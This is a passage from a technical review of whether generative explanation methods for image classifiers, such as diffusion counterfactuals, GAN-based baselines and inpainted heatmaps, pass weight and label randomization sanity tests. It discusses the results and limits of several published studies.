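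Väth and colleagues took 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes (cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito). They tried to move each photograph to each of 11 target classes, such as leopard, guacamole and volcano. They used four versions of the method, with and without the cone projection, and with and without the clean-image estimate that the classifier normally receives in place of the noisy image. Each version produced 3,300 images per classifier, or 92,400 images across all four versions and seven classifiers. The main comparison uses only the target closest in meaning to each source class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato, so each of its figures is based on 300 images.

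Write $f$ for the target classifier, $f_o$ for an oracle classifier, $c_f(x)$ for the counterfactual image made from photograph $x$, and $y_t$ for the target class. For $N$ photographs, *target accuracy* (TA) and *oracle target accuracy* (OTA) are

$$\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[f(c_f(x)) = y_t\big], \qquad \mathrm{OTA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[f_o(c_f(x)) = y_t\big],$$

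where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Target accuracy is the share of images that the target classifier itself puts in the target class, and oracle target accuracy is the share that another classifier puts there. If target accuracy is high and oracle target accuracy is low, most of the images are adversarial: they changed the target classifier's answer without showing the new class.

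LPIPS again measures how far a counterfactual is from its original. The study computes the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original photographs and their counterfactuals, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would score zero, the best possible score. A low FID can therefore mean that the images are realistic or only that they changed little. The study also uses a small, 64-feature version of FID, so its values of around 1 are not comparable with those that Farid and colleagues reported.

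The cone projection needs a closer look because the results depend on it. Let $g$ be the target classifier's gradient and $r$ the gradient of the attack-resistant helper. The method guides the diffusion model with

$$P(r) = \arg\min_{u \,:\, \angle(u,\, g) \,\le\, 30^\circ} \lVert u - r \rVert ,$$

the vector closest to $r$ among those within 30 degrees of $g$. If the helper's gradient already lies inside the cone, the method uses it as it is, and the target classifier has no further say in that step's direction. If it lies outside, the step normally ends up on the edge of the cone, tilted 30 degrees from the target classifier's gradient towards the helper's. The projection thus starts from the helper's gradient and corrects it towards the target classifier, although the usual description is that the helper removes noise from the target classifier's gradient. The helper in this study is Madry.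 When Madry is also the target classifier, the two gradients coincide and the projection does nothing.

### What the random classifier produced

RandomNet did not assign any of its images to the target class, with or without the cone projection. Väth and colleagues attribute this to its inability to classify images correctly, but that can't be the whole reason. Target accuracy requires only that RandomNet output the target class, and following a network's gradient usually raises the score of the chosen class. Perhaps the scores of an untrained AlexNet vary so little between images that the same class always scores highest.

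The oracles did detect the target class. The table shows oracle target accuracy in per cent. The study reports results without the projection as changes from the main version, so the values in the last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Oracle | AlexNet, with projection | RandomNet, with projection | AlexNet, no projection | RandomNet, no projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 32 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
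| AlexNet | – | 23 | – | 4 |
| UnetE | 43 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 38 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| SwinTFL | 39 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

Väth and colleagues had expected a random classifier to introduce no meaningful changes, and they call the result undesirable. They attribute it to the helper, whose knowledge of classes reaches the diffusion model through the projection. The table strongly supports this explanation, since the figures fall almost to zero without the projection. Removing the clean-image estimate instead barely changes RandomNet's figures, as one would expect if its own gradients contribute nothing with or without that estimate.

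The trained AlexNet also depends heavily on the helper. On average across the four oracles that judged both networks, it reaches the target class in 38 per cent of images with the projection and about 7 per cent without it. RandomNet does so in about 19 per cent with the projection and 1 per cent without it. With the helper, an untrained network therefore produces about half as much recognizable class content as a trained one. But the target classifier also contributes, since training it makes a larger difference with the helper (about 19 percentage points) than without it (about 6). This suggests that the two classifiers reinforce each other when their gradients partly agree.

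When Madry guides the diffusion model as the target classifier, the other trained networks recognize the target class in 66 to 76 per cent of the images. Restricting Madry's gradient to a cone around RandomNet's reduces this to between 14 and 23 per cent. So the random gradient affected the output, mostly by hindering Madry's guidance.

The random classifier also changed the photographs somewhat less. The average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.26 for RandomNet and 0.32 for trained AlexNet, and without the projection these fell to about 0.22 and 0.28. In the main version, the two networks had nearly the same FID (1.18 and 1.16), so a user who judged the method by the realism of its pictures would have had little reason to suspect that one set came from an untrained network.

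SIMCLR classifies 74.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, yet the five oracles recognized the target class in only 7 to 20 per cent of the images it guided. Each oracle recognized the target class less often in these images than in those guided by RandomNet. Väth and colleagues speculate that SIMCLR's self-supervised features do not suit the task, and that its gradients often conflict with the helper's.

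Without the clean-image estimate, SIMCLR and RandomNet become almost indistinguishable. SIMCLR's target accuracy falls from 45 per cent to zero. Its oracle figures become 22, 24, 22, 15 and 14 per cent (in the order of the table), against 21, 25, 22, 14 and 13 for RandomNet. LPIPS is 0.26 for both, and FID is 1.20 against 1.15. This is the closest match between a trained and a random classifier in the study's results, though the study does not draw the comparison. The likely reason is that SIMCLR never learned from noisy images, so its gradients on them are about as uninformative as random ones, and the helper supplies the same push in both cases. Although the match occurs only in a deliberately weakened version of the method and compares two different architectures, it shows that a trained classifier can lose its influence without being randomized.

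### How much the comparison can establish

The study compares images from the trained and random classifiers through averages, not one by one. Two images at distances of 0.26 and 0.32 from the same photograph could be nearly identical, or one could have a changed coat and the other a changed background. So the results show that RandomNet's images often contain the target class, but not that they look like trained AlexNet's.

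An image-by-image comparison would require matching random seeds. Farid and colleagues generated counterfactuals of the same photographs with five seeds. Their sampler is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the noise they add to the photograph before sampling. The seed still influenced which features appeared or disappeared, from coarse shapes to details.

Without an unguided baseline, we also can't tell how often plain denoising would turn a half-noised cheetah into a leopard. RandomNet's low oracle figures without the projection suggest that it rarely would, but RandomNet's meaningless guidance might also damage leopard-like features that plain denoising would have produced. The baseline matters even more for LPIPS, because if denoising alone moved an image by about 0.2, most of the visible change under trained AlexNet would have little to do with AlexNet.

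Madry's evaluation of RandomNet's images is partly circular, because Madry is both one of the oracles and the helper that pushed those images towards the target class. This does not explain the main result, because trained AlexNet and UnetE, which had no part in making the images, gave slightly higher figures than Madry's 21 per cent. More generally, all the oracles were trained on ImageNet and may respond to the same superficial cues, such as a patch of rosettes on an animal that a person would still call a cheetah.

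The figures also vary widely between source classes. For RandomNet, the standard deviation of oracle target accuracy is 11 to 16 percentage points. With six source classes, each average is therefore uncertain by roughly 4 to 7 points. The drop after removing the projection is large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty, but the gap between AlexNet and RandomNet measured with Madry (32 against 21 per cent) is not very reliable.

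The results also depend on the target class. For the ten less suitable targets per source class, such as guacamole for a cheetah, the oracles detect the target class in 5 to 8 per cent of RandomNet's images, compared with 18 to 22 per cent of trained AlexNet's. The random network therefore does relatively better on closely related pairs, which need only a small change and are the ones users are most likely to ask about.

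### Rejecting images that do not flip the decision

Väth and colleagues propose discarding every image that the target classifier does not put in the target class. This would discard all of RandomNet's images, because its target accuracy is zero, and a user would get no explanation instead of a misleading one. The check takes only one more run of the classifier per image and would keep 99 per cent of trained AlexNet's images, so there is little reason not to adopt it.

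However, the rejection step checks the target classifier's answer, not where the class content came from. Without the projection, about 98 per cent of the images generated for the trained AlexNet flip its decision, but the oracles recognize the target class in only 3 to 10 per cent of them. AlexNet evidently can classify an image as "leopard" without a recognizable leopard in it. With the projection, the images still flip the decision, and leopards appear much more often. The rejection step accepts nearly all the images in both cases, and a user cannot tell from it whether the spots in an accepted image reflect AlexNet or Madry.

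Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, measured how often different methods flip a classifier's decision. An ordinary adversarial attack succeeded on 99.8 per cent of handwritten digits and on all the clothing images. Khorram and Li warn that relying on this measure alone can be misleading, and a rejection step relies on the same measure.

Another reason the remedy works so well here is that RandomNet never outputs the target class. Suppose a random network with only two classes, "healthy" and "ill", classifies every X-ray as healthy. Every image that the method made for the class "healthy" would then pass, even an unchanged X-ray. Images made with a network trained on shuffled labels might pass even more often, since its outputs vary and its gradients may well be able to change them.

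The rejection step also complicates a randomization test. The method would return a picture for the trained classifier and nothing for the random one, so it would formally pass. But users would see the same pictures as before, with the same contribution from the helper. It would be better to run the test before the rejection step and report the share of rejected images separately.

### The same test without a generator

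If the helper is responsible for the surviving class content, a method without any second trained network should lose that content when its classifier becomes random. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes such a method. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen unit $v$ of the target network, by solving

$$\max_z \; f_v\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - \lambda \,\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - f_\ell\big(\tau(x_0)\big) \big\rVert .$$

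Here $z$ describes the image by its spatial frequencies, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns it back into pixels, and $\tau$ applies random crops and noise. The first term is the unit's response. The second keeps the image close to the photograph, measured by the activations $f_\ell$ of a layer of the same network, preferably an early one. The choice of frequencies, crops and penalty still biases the result toward natural-looking images, but no information about classes comes from another network.

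The paper's appendix applies cascading randomization to the method, using a photograph of a junco (a small bird) and its four highest-scoring classes. With the trained network, the edits move the bird towards each chosen bird species. As more layers become random, the edits move it towards seemingly arbitrary targets, and eventually the photograph stops changing. The only evidence is one grid of pictures, without similarity scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if all the class content comes from the target network. RandomNet's images, by contrast, still showed the target class in about a fifth of cases.

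The unchanged photographs at the end are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the penalty dominates once enough layers are random. The test used $\lambda = 0.1$ throughout, but the paper also reports that each network has its own range of useful values for $\lambda$. Below that range the penalty has no visible effect, and above it the photograph does not visibly change. The range differed clearly between the two trained networks compared, InceptionV1 and VGG11, and varied much less between images. A randomized network is in effect a different network, so 0.1 may be too high for it. With a smaller $\lambda$, the edits might return, though probably as meaningless patterns. The test therefore confirms that recognizable bird features depend on training, but the lack of change at the end may be due to the choice of $\lambda$.

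### Autoencoders and GANs

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, ran the test on a method that does use a generator, and theirs is the one case that comes with a numerical measure of similarity. They wanted to show radiologists why a classifier sees a disease in a chest X-ray. Their method, Latent Shift, uses an autoencoder trained separately from the classifier. It moves the X-ray's code $z$ along the classifier's gradient and turns the result back into an image with the decoder $D$:

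$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$

Varying $\lambda$ gives a series of images in which, for example, a heart grows or shrinks, and the researchers join them into a short animation. They also make a heatmap of the largest absolute difference at each pixel between any shifted image and the unshifted reconstruction $D(z)$. The reconstruction is this method's unguided baseline, so the heatmap shows only changes that the classifier's gradient caused.

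They then randomized the classifier layer by layer from the output end, kept the autoencoder fixed, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the new and original heatmaps for 40 X-rays. The correlation fell faster for Latent Shift than for the three methods they tested without a generator: plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The guided backpropagation heatmaps again stayed very similar to the originals even after they had randomized a large part of the network. Results were similar across diseases. Cohen and colleagues plot the correlations but don't list the values.

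This is evidence against a general claim that generators make explanations insensitive to the classifier. Unlike the prior in the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the decoder here probably allows changes in many directions, because the code has 4,608 numbers. The researchers also built autoencoders with smaller codes, which controlled the size of the heart more clearly, while larger codes gave spotty changes. They did not repeat the randomization test with the smaller codes. Doing so would be a good experiment, because a decoder that can do little except resize hearts might resize them for a random classifier too.

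The test compares the heatmaps but not the animations, which the radiologists also saw. A random classifier could still produce an animation of a realistic-looking heart that grows and shrinks, but in a different pattern. The range of $\lambda$ may also affect the result. The researchers normally choose it for each image by moving the code until the prediction has dropped by a set amount, but they do not explain how they chose it for randomized networks, whose predictions may hardly change. If they moved the code much further than usual, the heatmap could have changed because of distortion.

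Even without guidance, passing an X-ray through the autoencoder lowered the predicted probability of a disease by 0.12 on average when the disease was present and by 0.04 when it was absent. The reconstruction therefore lacks some of the information the classifiers rely on. An explanation made with this autoencoder may respond properly to randomization and still leave out some of this information.

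Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, tested a GAN in two arrangements, and the classifier's place in the GAN's training made all the difference. Their generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and a target class $c$ and produces a similar image $\tilde x = G(x, c)$ of that class. It serves as the point of comparison for a heatmap, so that the map can answer questions such as "why a 0 and not a 6?" They started from StarGAN, a network for translating images between classes. StarGAN normally trains its own class detector, which they replaced with the target classifier $S$, its weights frozen. The generator then learns to minimize

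$$\lambda_1 \log\big(1 - D(\tilde x)\big) - \lambda_2 \log S_c(\tilde x) + \lambda_3 \lVert x - G(\tilde x, c') \rVert_1 + \lambda_4 \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator $D$ classifies as real, and the second rewards a high score for class $c$ from the target classifier. The third makes it possible to translate the image back to its original class $c'$, and the fourth keeps the new image close to the original.

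They ran cascading randomization on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The random weights had the same overall size as the trained ones, which reduces the problem of unequal gradients. When the GAN's training loop included the target classifier, both the generated digits and the heatmaps changed as the layers were randomized. In a second arrangement, the GAN trained its own class detector without the target classifier, and the digits and heatmaps stayed the same as the layers were randomized.

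For the digits, this second result follows from the design, because the generator receives nothing from the classifier and so its output can't change when the classifier does. The heatmaps are more informative because the heatmap method does use the classifier. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies the difference $x - \tilde x$ by an average gradient, so the map is zero wherever the two digits agree and tends to follow the strokes where they differ. Randomizing the classifier changed the average gradient, but the generator's strokes still dominated the heatmap.

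The first arrangement passes the test, with two reservations. A trained generator always gives the same output for the same input, so the digits could change only because the researchers trained a new generator for each randomized classifier. But two GANs trained from different starting weights may differ even with the same classifier, and the main text includes no control that retrains the GAN while keeping the classifier fixed. The main text also shows the results only as pictures, without similarity scores.

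In their comparison, the generator that used the trained classifier and the one that didn't produced similar digits. This is roughly what Artelt and Hammer's theorems predict for accurate classifiers and strict realism. Randomizing the classifier changes the explanation, but when the classifier is good, a generator can produce much the same picture without it.

### Later methods

A brief search found no weight randomization test of several well-known explainers that produce images, though one may exist in an appendix or in code. These explainers include StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN using the classifier's outputs; DiVE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder for several different counterfactuals; and the diffusion methods DiME and ACE. Khorram and Li's method learns to move the codes of a pretrained GAN or autoencoder. They evaluate it by whether its images flip the classifier's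 decision, stay close to the original and look real, and their main text reports no test with a randomized classifier. Anyone running such a test would have to retrain the mapping between codes for each random network and check for class information that enters through the real target-class images used in that training.

The helper's effect on a random classifier does not seem to have attracted much attention either. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 review, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues discuss cone projections and intermediate denoising as ways to handle noisy images, but do not mention the random network. They also note that the field lacks a universal benchmark. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes the cone projection, accurately, as a way to stabilize guidance for classifiers that do not resist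 attacks, but omits the drawback.

Some newer methods avoid the attack-resistant classifier that Väth and colleagues blame. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining ordinary classifiers without one. The method uses a heatmap to choose the region to edit, then combines an adversarial attack on the target classifier with a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image. This removes one source of outside class knowledge, but the choice of heatmap can now affect the test result. If the heatmap came from a technique that hardly reacts to randomization, such as guided backpropagation, the method would edit the same region for a trained and a random classifier, even if the edits themselves differed.

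*FiRe* (2026), which proposes its own diffusion-based explainer, points out that several recent competitors rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier. Among them are TiME and PRISM, which guide the image with text. A text prompt that names the target class can bring in class content just as a class label can. For text-guided methods, the most useful control would be to run the same prompt with no classifier.

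## Heatmaps that use a generator to fill in removed regions

An inpainted heatmap records only how far the class probability falls when a generator fills a hole in the photograph. It contains no generated pixels, unlike a counterfactual explanation, which shows the user a generated image and can therefore display the learned prior directly. If a classifier gives every image the same score, the heatmap is blank, however realistic the filler is. These heatmaps should therefore change when the classifier's weights are randomized, and in the few tests so far, they did. The learned prior can still influence the heatmap because it determines how much the filler differs from the original region.

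### Three methods with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen explained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They paired each classifier with its own copy of the inpainter DeepFill-v1, which DeepFill's developers had trained on the same data set without using the classifier.

The sliding patch measured 29 by 29 pixels and moved in steps of three pixels. LIME divided each photograph into 50 segments and scored 1,000 altered versions of it. Neither method needed any change beyond the new filler. The third method, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the class probability when the photograph is blurred under it. Adding an inpainter did not make its maps more accurate in preliminary experiments, because the search was unstable and the terms that favour small, smooth masks left the inpainter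 little influence. Agarwal and Nguyen dropped these terms. Their version, MP2, starts with an empty mask on a grid of 28 by 28 cells and repeatedly adds the two cells with the largest gradients. MP2-G runs the same search with inpainting instead of blur.

To test how well each filler removes an object, the researchers used a segmentation network to locate the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then filled its outline in four ways. They ran a separate classifier, Inception-v3, on the filled images and measured how similar the images were to the originals.

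| Filler | Birds still recognized | Similarity (MS-SSIM) | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

Inpainting does better than blur and grey on all three measures, but random noise does better than inpainting, even though a bird-shaped patch of noise looks nothing like a photograph. A low recognition rate is therefore not enough to justify using an inpainter. Inception-v3 may fail to recognize the bird because the evidence is gone or because the image looks unnatural, and inpainting makes the second explanation less likely. The 8.9 per cent recognition rate that remains after inpainting is also hard to interpret. The inpainter may have redrawn parts of some birds, or Inception-v3 may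 recognize some species partly by their habitat, which a faithful heatmap ought to show.

Replacing a 53 by 53 pixel patch entirely outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average with grey filler and by 0.04 with inpainting. When LIME's segments were filled with grey, the classifier gave about a fifth of the altered images one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainted segments, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. Grey filler evidently adds its own pattern to the scores, and inpainting avoids much of it.

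The gains in accuracy were smaller. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the most important pixels and counted how often it missed the object. With inpainting, the error on ImageNet fell from 41.9 to 38.95 per cent for the sliding patch, from 28.05 to 26.55 for LIME, and from 24.4 to 24.03 for MP2. A box around the whole image does about as well as the inpainted sliding patch. Most of MP2's improvement over the original Meaningful Perturbation, which had an error of 29.35 per cent, came from simplifying the search rather than from inpainting. All three methods also improved on the deletion metric, which blanks out the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the probability falls. But this produces the same kind of unrealistic image that the inpainter was meant to avoid.

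A map's ability to locate objects is also weak evidence that it depends on the classifier. An inpainter usually changes an object more than the plain sky around it, so a map of how much the inpainter changed each region might locate objects fairly well without using a classifier. The comparison did not include such a map.

The main text reports no randomization test. Its robustness tests use the same similarity measures as Adebayo and colleagues, but keep the classifier fixed and vary the patch size, the random seed or the mask resolution. Maps made with the inpainter were more consistent in almost every comparison. This could mean that they contain fewer artefacts, or that the inpainter, which was the same in every run, determines more of the map. Randomizing the classifier would have helped to decide between these explanations.

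The generator clearly interfered with the scores in one setting. FIDO, the earlier inpainting method, can search for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's answer while an inpainter fills in everything else. When the inpainter DeepFill-v1 was given only a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. The class probability may stay high partly because of these added features, so the map could leave out parts of the real bird that the classifier needs. Agarwal and Nguyen avoided this by removing the object and keeping the background, which is closer to the task DeepFill-v1 was trained for.

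### How the filler shapes a random classifier's map

A short calculation shows how the inpainter could affect the map even without copying class content. Suppose the classifier's score is linear, $s(x) = w \cdot x$. If $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the photograph with region $i$ filled in, the importance of that region is

$$A_i = s(x) - s(\bar x^{\,i}) = w \cdot (x - \bar x^{\,i}).$$

If we draw every weight in $w$ independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $A_i$ is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma \lVert x - \bar x^{\,i} \rVert$. Its sign is random, but its typical size is proportional to how much the inpainter changed the region. If the inpainter changes a face ten times as much as a patch of sky, the face's importance under a random classifier will typically be about ten times as large in magnitude.

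A trained classifier may also give the face more importance. The two signed maps would then have no consistent correlation, but their absolute values could look alike. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a reason to check whether the same happens with them. If the inpainter restores a region exactly, any classifier's map will give that region zero importance, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

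### A learned sampler and both randomization tests

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, ran both a weight and a label randomization test on heatmaps made by replacing parts of an image with content from a learned generator. Their generator, PatchSampler, is a small convolutional network. It takes the 24 by 24 pixels around an 8 by 8 patch and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values of each pixel and colour channel in the patch. They trained it in advance on the ImageNet training images, separately from VGG19, the classifier they explained.

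For each patch $x_i$, the method draws eight replacements and averages the classifier's predictions, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the image:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde x_i^{(n)}\big), \qquad N = 8.$$

DeepFill-v1, by contrast, returns only one filler for each hole. From the average, Yi and colleagues compute two maps. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) map shows how strongly each patch supports a chosen class $y$, and the information gain map shows how much it tells the classifier about all classes together:

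$$\mathrm{PMI}_i(y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}, \qquad \mathrm{Gain}_i = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathrm{PMI}_i(y).$$

If the probability of "ostrich" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the method replaces a patch, the patch provides one bit of support for "ostrich". A negative PMI means the patch is evidence against the class. The information gain is an average of PMI values but can never be negative. Yi and colleagues point out that a region receives high importance only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. Relevance depends on the classifier, and predictability depends on PatchSampler.

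In the weight test, Yi and colleagues randomized VGG19 from the output layer down to the first convolutional layer, and both maps became less and less like the originals. By the end, no pixel in the information gain map provided any information. In the label test, they retrained VGG19 on ImageNet images with random labels, and both maps looked completely different from those of the properly trained network. Pearson and rank correlations confirmed these visual comparisons. They conclude that both maps pass both tests.

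A blank map is arguably the right explanation of a network that has stopped responding to its input. The result for the information gain map is more informative than the one for PMI because information gain has no sign, so random signs cannot hide a resemblance between the maps. By the same reasoning as in the linear example, information gain for a random network should be largest where PatchSampler changes the image most. The lack of resemblance therefore suggests that the sampler's changes did not dominate the original map.

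The evidence is thin, however. The numerical comparison covers one photograph of an ostrich. A pair of maps took up to half an hour on one graphics processor, so randomizing 19 layers in turn could take about ten hours per photograph. The researchers mention settings that would cut the time to a couple of minutes per pair, making a larger test practical. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they do not report how well VGG19 fitted the random labels in the label test. If it had not learned them, it would probably have given every image similar scores, and the maps would be blank for the same reason as in the weight test.

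Some of their other results suggest that the maps follow the target classifier. They made maps for VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on photographs that all four classified identically. The maps agreed for some photographs and marked different areas for others. PatchSampler was the same throughout, and drawing more samples hardly changed the maps, so most of the differences probably came from the classifiers. The maps for several photographs labelled "Band Aid" marked the printed brand name, and when the researchers erased letters one at a time, the class probability fell sharply after the first few.

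They also respond to the objection that it makes little sense to explain one black box with another. Anyone can look at the patches that PatchSampler draws and see what the classifier received in place of the original. This works well for obvious faults, such as a beak in the background. It is less helpful when the patches look fine but are so close to the original that the heatmap assigns no importance to a region that matters.

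### An adversarially trained generator that does not draw images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, also use a component they call a generator, but it does a different job. Their method, InputIBA, makes a heatmap by covering as much of the image as possible with noise while keeping the classifier's prediction. It has three steps:

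- At a deep layer of the classifier, the method mixes noise into the features $R$, giving $Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$, and searches for the mask $\lambda$ that lets through the least information while preserving the prediction.
- The generator then learns a mask for the image itself, together with the mean and spread of the noise. When the noisy image passes through the classifier, the resulting deep features should have the same distribution as those from the first step. A discriminator learns to tell the two sets of features apart, and the generator learns to fool it.
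- Starting from this image mask, a final search finds the smallest amount of image information that preserves the prediction, and the resulting mask is the heatmap.

The method trains this generator afterwards for each photograph, using the target classifier's features. The generator fills the covered areas with noise and has no learned prior about what photographs look like.

Zhang and colleagues randomized VGG16 layer by layer from the output end and compared the new heatmaps with the originals for 1,000 ImageNet images. Average SSIM dropped quickly to about zero. This test is much larger than the one on the ostrich, but it provides little evidence about inpainters because each randomized classifier gets a newly trained generator. The classifier and generator therefore change together, as in the GANMEX arrangement that passed. The researchers do not describe a control that repeats the explanation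 for the unchanged classifier, although a drop to zero is probably too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

### A bound on how far a heatmap can change

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study in general how a heatmap responds when the classifier changes. They cover methods that remove features, score what is left and combine the scores linearly. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for one class and $x_S$ the features that remain. The score without the others is an average over replacement values $x_{\bar S}$ from some distribution $q$:

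$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big].$$

The replacement for a removed region can be a fixed baseline such as grey, or it can be drawn from one of two distributions. The marginal distribution takes values from other examples, whether or not they fit the remaining features, while the conditional distribution contains only values that fit them. A perfect version of PatchSampler would draw from the conditional distribution.

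Write $\phi(f, x)$ for the list of importance values of the $d$ features. For two classifiers $f$ and $f'$, the theorem states that

$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; \lVert f - f' \rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\lVert f - f' \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between the two classifiers' scores on any relevant input. The constant $2\sqrt d$ applies to occlusion (removing one feature at a time) and to Shapley and Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over many sets of other features. The occlusion case is easy to verify. If the scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, neither do their averages. Each importance value is the score with the feature minus the score without it, so it can change by at most $2\varepsilon$. Over $d$ features, the total distance is at most $\sqrt{d \cdot 4\varepsilon^2} = 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$.

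The replacement determines which inputs are relevant. With a fixed baseline or the marginal distribution, the maximum is taken over all possible inputs, including photographs with grey squares. The conditional distribution produces only realistic inputs, so only differences between classifiers on those inputs count. Two classifiers that agree on all realistic images therefore receive identical heatmaps, however much they disagree on other images.

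Lin and colleagues show this with a small artificial example in which the first two of four features are always equal. One classifier uses the first feature and ignores the second, and the other does the reverse. The two classifiers' importance values are nearly the same under conditional removal but can differ greatly under the other two kinds of replacement. A heatmap made with conditional removal therefore cannot show which of the two features a classifier uses. Artelt and Hammer's result for counterfactuals similarly implies that, when counterfactuals must be strictly realistic, accurate classifiers can share an explanation even if they work differently.

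Ignoring unrealistic inputs also protects against one way of deceiving explanation methods. Lin and colleagues recount how other researchers hid a classifier's use of a sensitive feature, such as race, from LIME and SHAP (a method for estimating Shapley values). The researchers changed how the classifier behaves on the unrealistic inputs that these methods create. Conditional removal never queries those inputs, so the trick does not work against it.

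The theorem assumes exact conditional sampling, and real generators sometimes produce unrealistic fillers. A more general version allows for this. If a share $Q$ of the filled-in images is realistic, the two classifiers differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on realistic images, and scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, then the averaged scores differ by at most

$$\varepsilon Q + 2B(1 - Q).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $Q = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the limit is 0.245, nearly five times the limit for a perfect generator. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, which lowers it to 0.145. Even a few bad fillers can therefore make the heatmap depend on behaviour that the user would never see on real images.

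The bound doesn't show that a method will pass a randomization test. It guarantees that a small change to the classifier causes only a small change in the heatmap, but a method passes if a large change to the classifier causes a large change in the heatmap. A method that returned a blank map for every classifier would satisfy the bound and fail the test. The bound also rules nothing out when the classifiers are very different. If an image has 49 patches and the scores of a trained and a random classifier differ by 1 on some realistic image, the limit is $2\sqrt{49} = 14$, which is the largest possible distance between two occlusion maps of 49 patches. Lin and colleagues say their theory suggests that these methods should pass, but the evidence for this comes from their experiments.

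They ran cascading randomization on four data sets, which were white wines (a table of 11 chemical measurements), MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). As a control, they computed the explanation of the unchanged network twice to see how much it varied by chance. For the wines, the correlation with the original explanation fell to about zero once the whole network was random, but it stayed at about 0.5 for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. The image data showed similar trends. With some randomized networks, every patch of a photograph had the same importance, so the correlation was undefined and the plots have gaps.

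For images, they replaced the removed patches with zeros or the average of the training images, because conditional sampling takes a lot of computation and is less common for images. For the wines, they also trained a conditional variational autoencoder to generate replacement values. The randomization test used the same settings, so it appears to include explanations that use generated values, though these values replaced the wines' 11 measurements rather than image pixels.

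### What a pass shows for inpainted heatmaps

Passing the randomization test shows that the classifier's scores affect the heatmap. Guided backpropagation fails the test, but a method that subtracts one score from another is very unlikely to fail, because a random network's scores change little or in arbitrary directions when a region is replaced. The results for methods that fill the regions with zeros or averages support this, since they passed without a generator. Passing is therefore weaker evidence about an inpainter's influence than it would be for a method that shows generated images.

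A map can pass the randomization test even when the inpainter has hidden important regions. Suppose a classifier recognizes zebras entirely by their stripes, and the inpainter continues the stripes perfectly across every small hole. The class probability never falls, so the map gives the stripes no importance. A random classifier might produce a map with a few arbitrary spots instead. The two maps would differ, so the method would pass despite missing the only feature the classifier uses. Larger holes would help here, and Yi and colleagues recommend trying several patch sizes, though their reason is to make the maps easier to read.

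Changing the filler while keeping the trained classifier fixed would be a more direct check. Yi and colleagues compared PatchSampler with black, noise, the average colour of the patch, a Gaussian model and an inpainter, but they used deletion scores, which do not show whether the same regions stayed important. The missing experiment would compare three maps for each of many photographs: one from the trained classifier, one from a randomized classifier, and one of how much the inpainter changed each region. If the absolute values of the first two maps both closely follow the third, the inpainter largely determines where the heatmap can show anything, even if the signed maps pass the randomization test.

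## Retraining the classifier on altered labels or altered images

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is hard to say what a faithful explanation of it should look like. If researchers instead retrain the network on shuffled labels or altered photographs, they know something about what it learned and can look for that in the explanation. A brief search found no label randomization test of an explainer that produces images. But Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers on altered photographs in 2016, and the images they made with their generator showed the alterations.

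### What a network learns from shuffled labels

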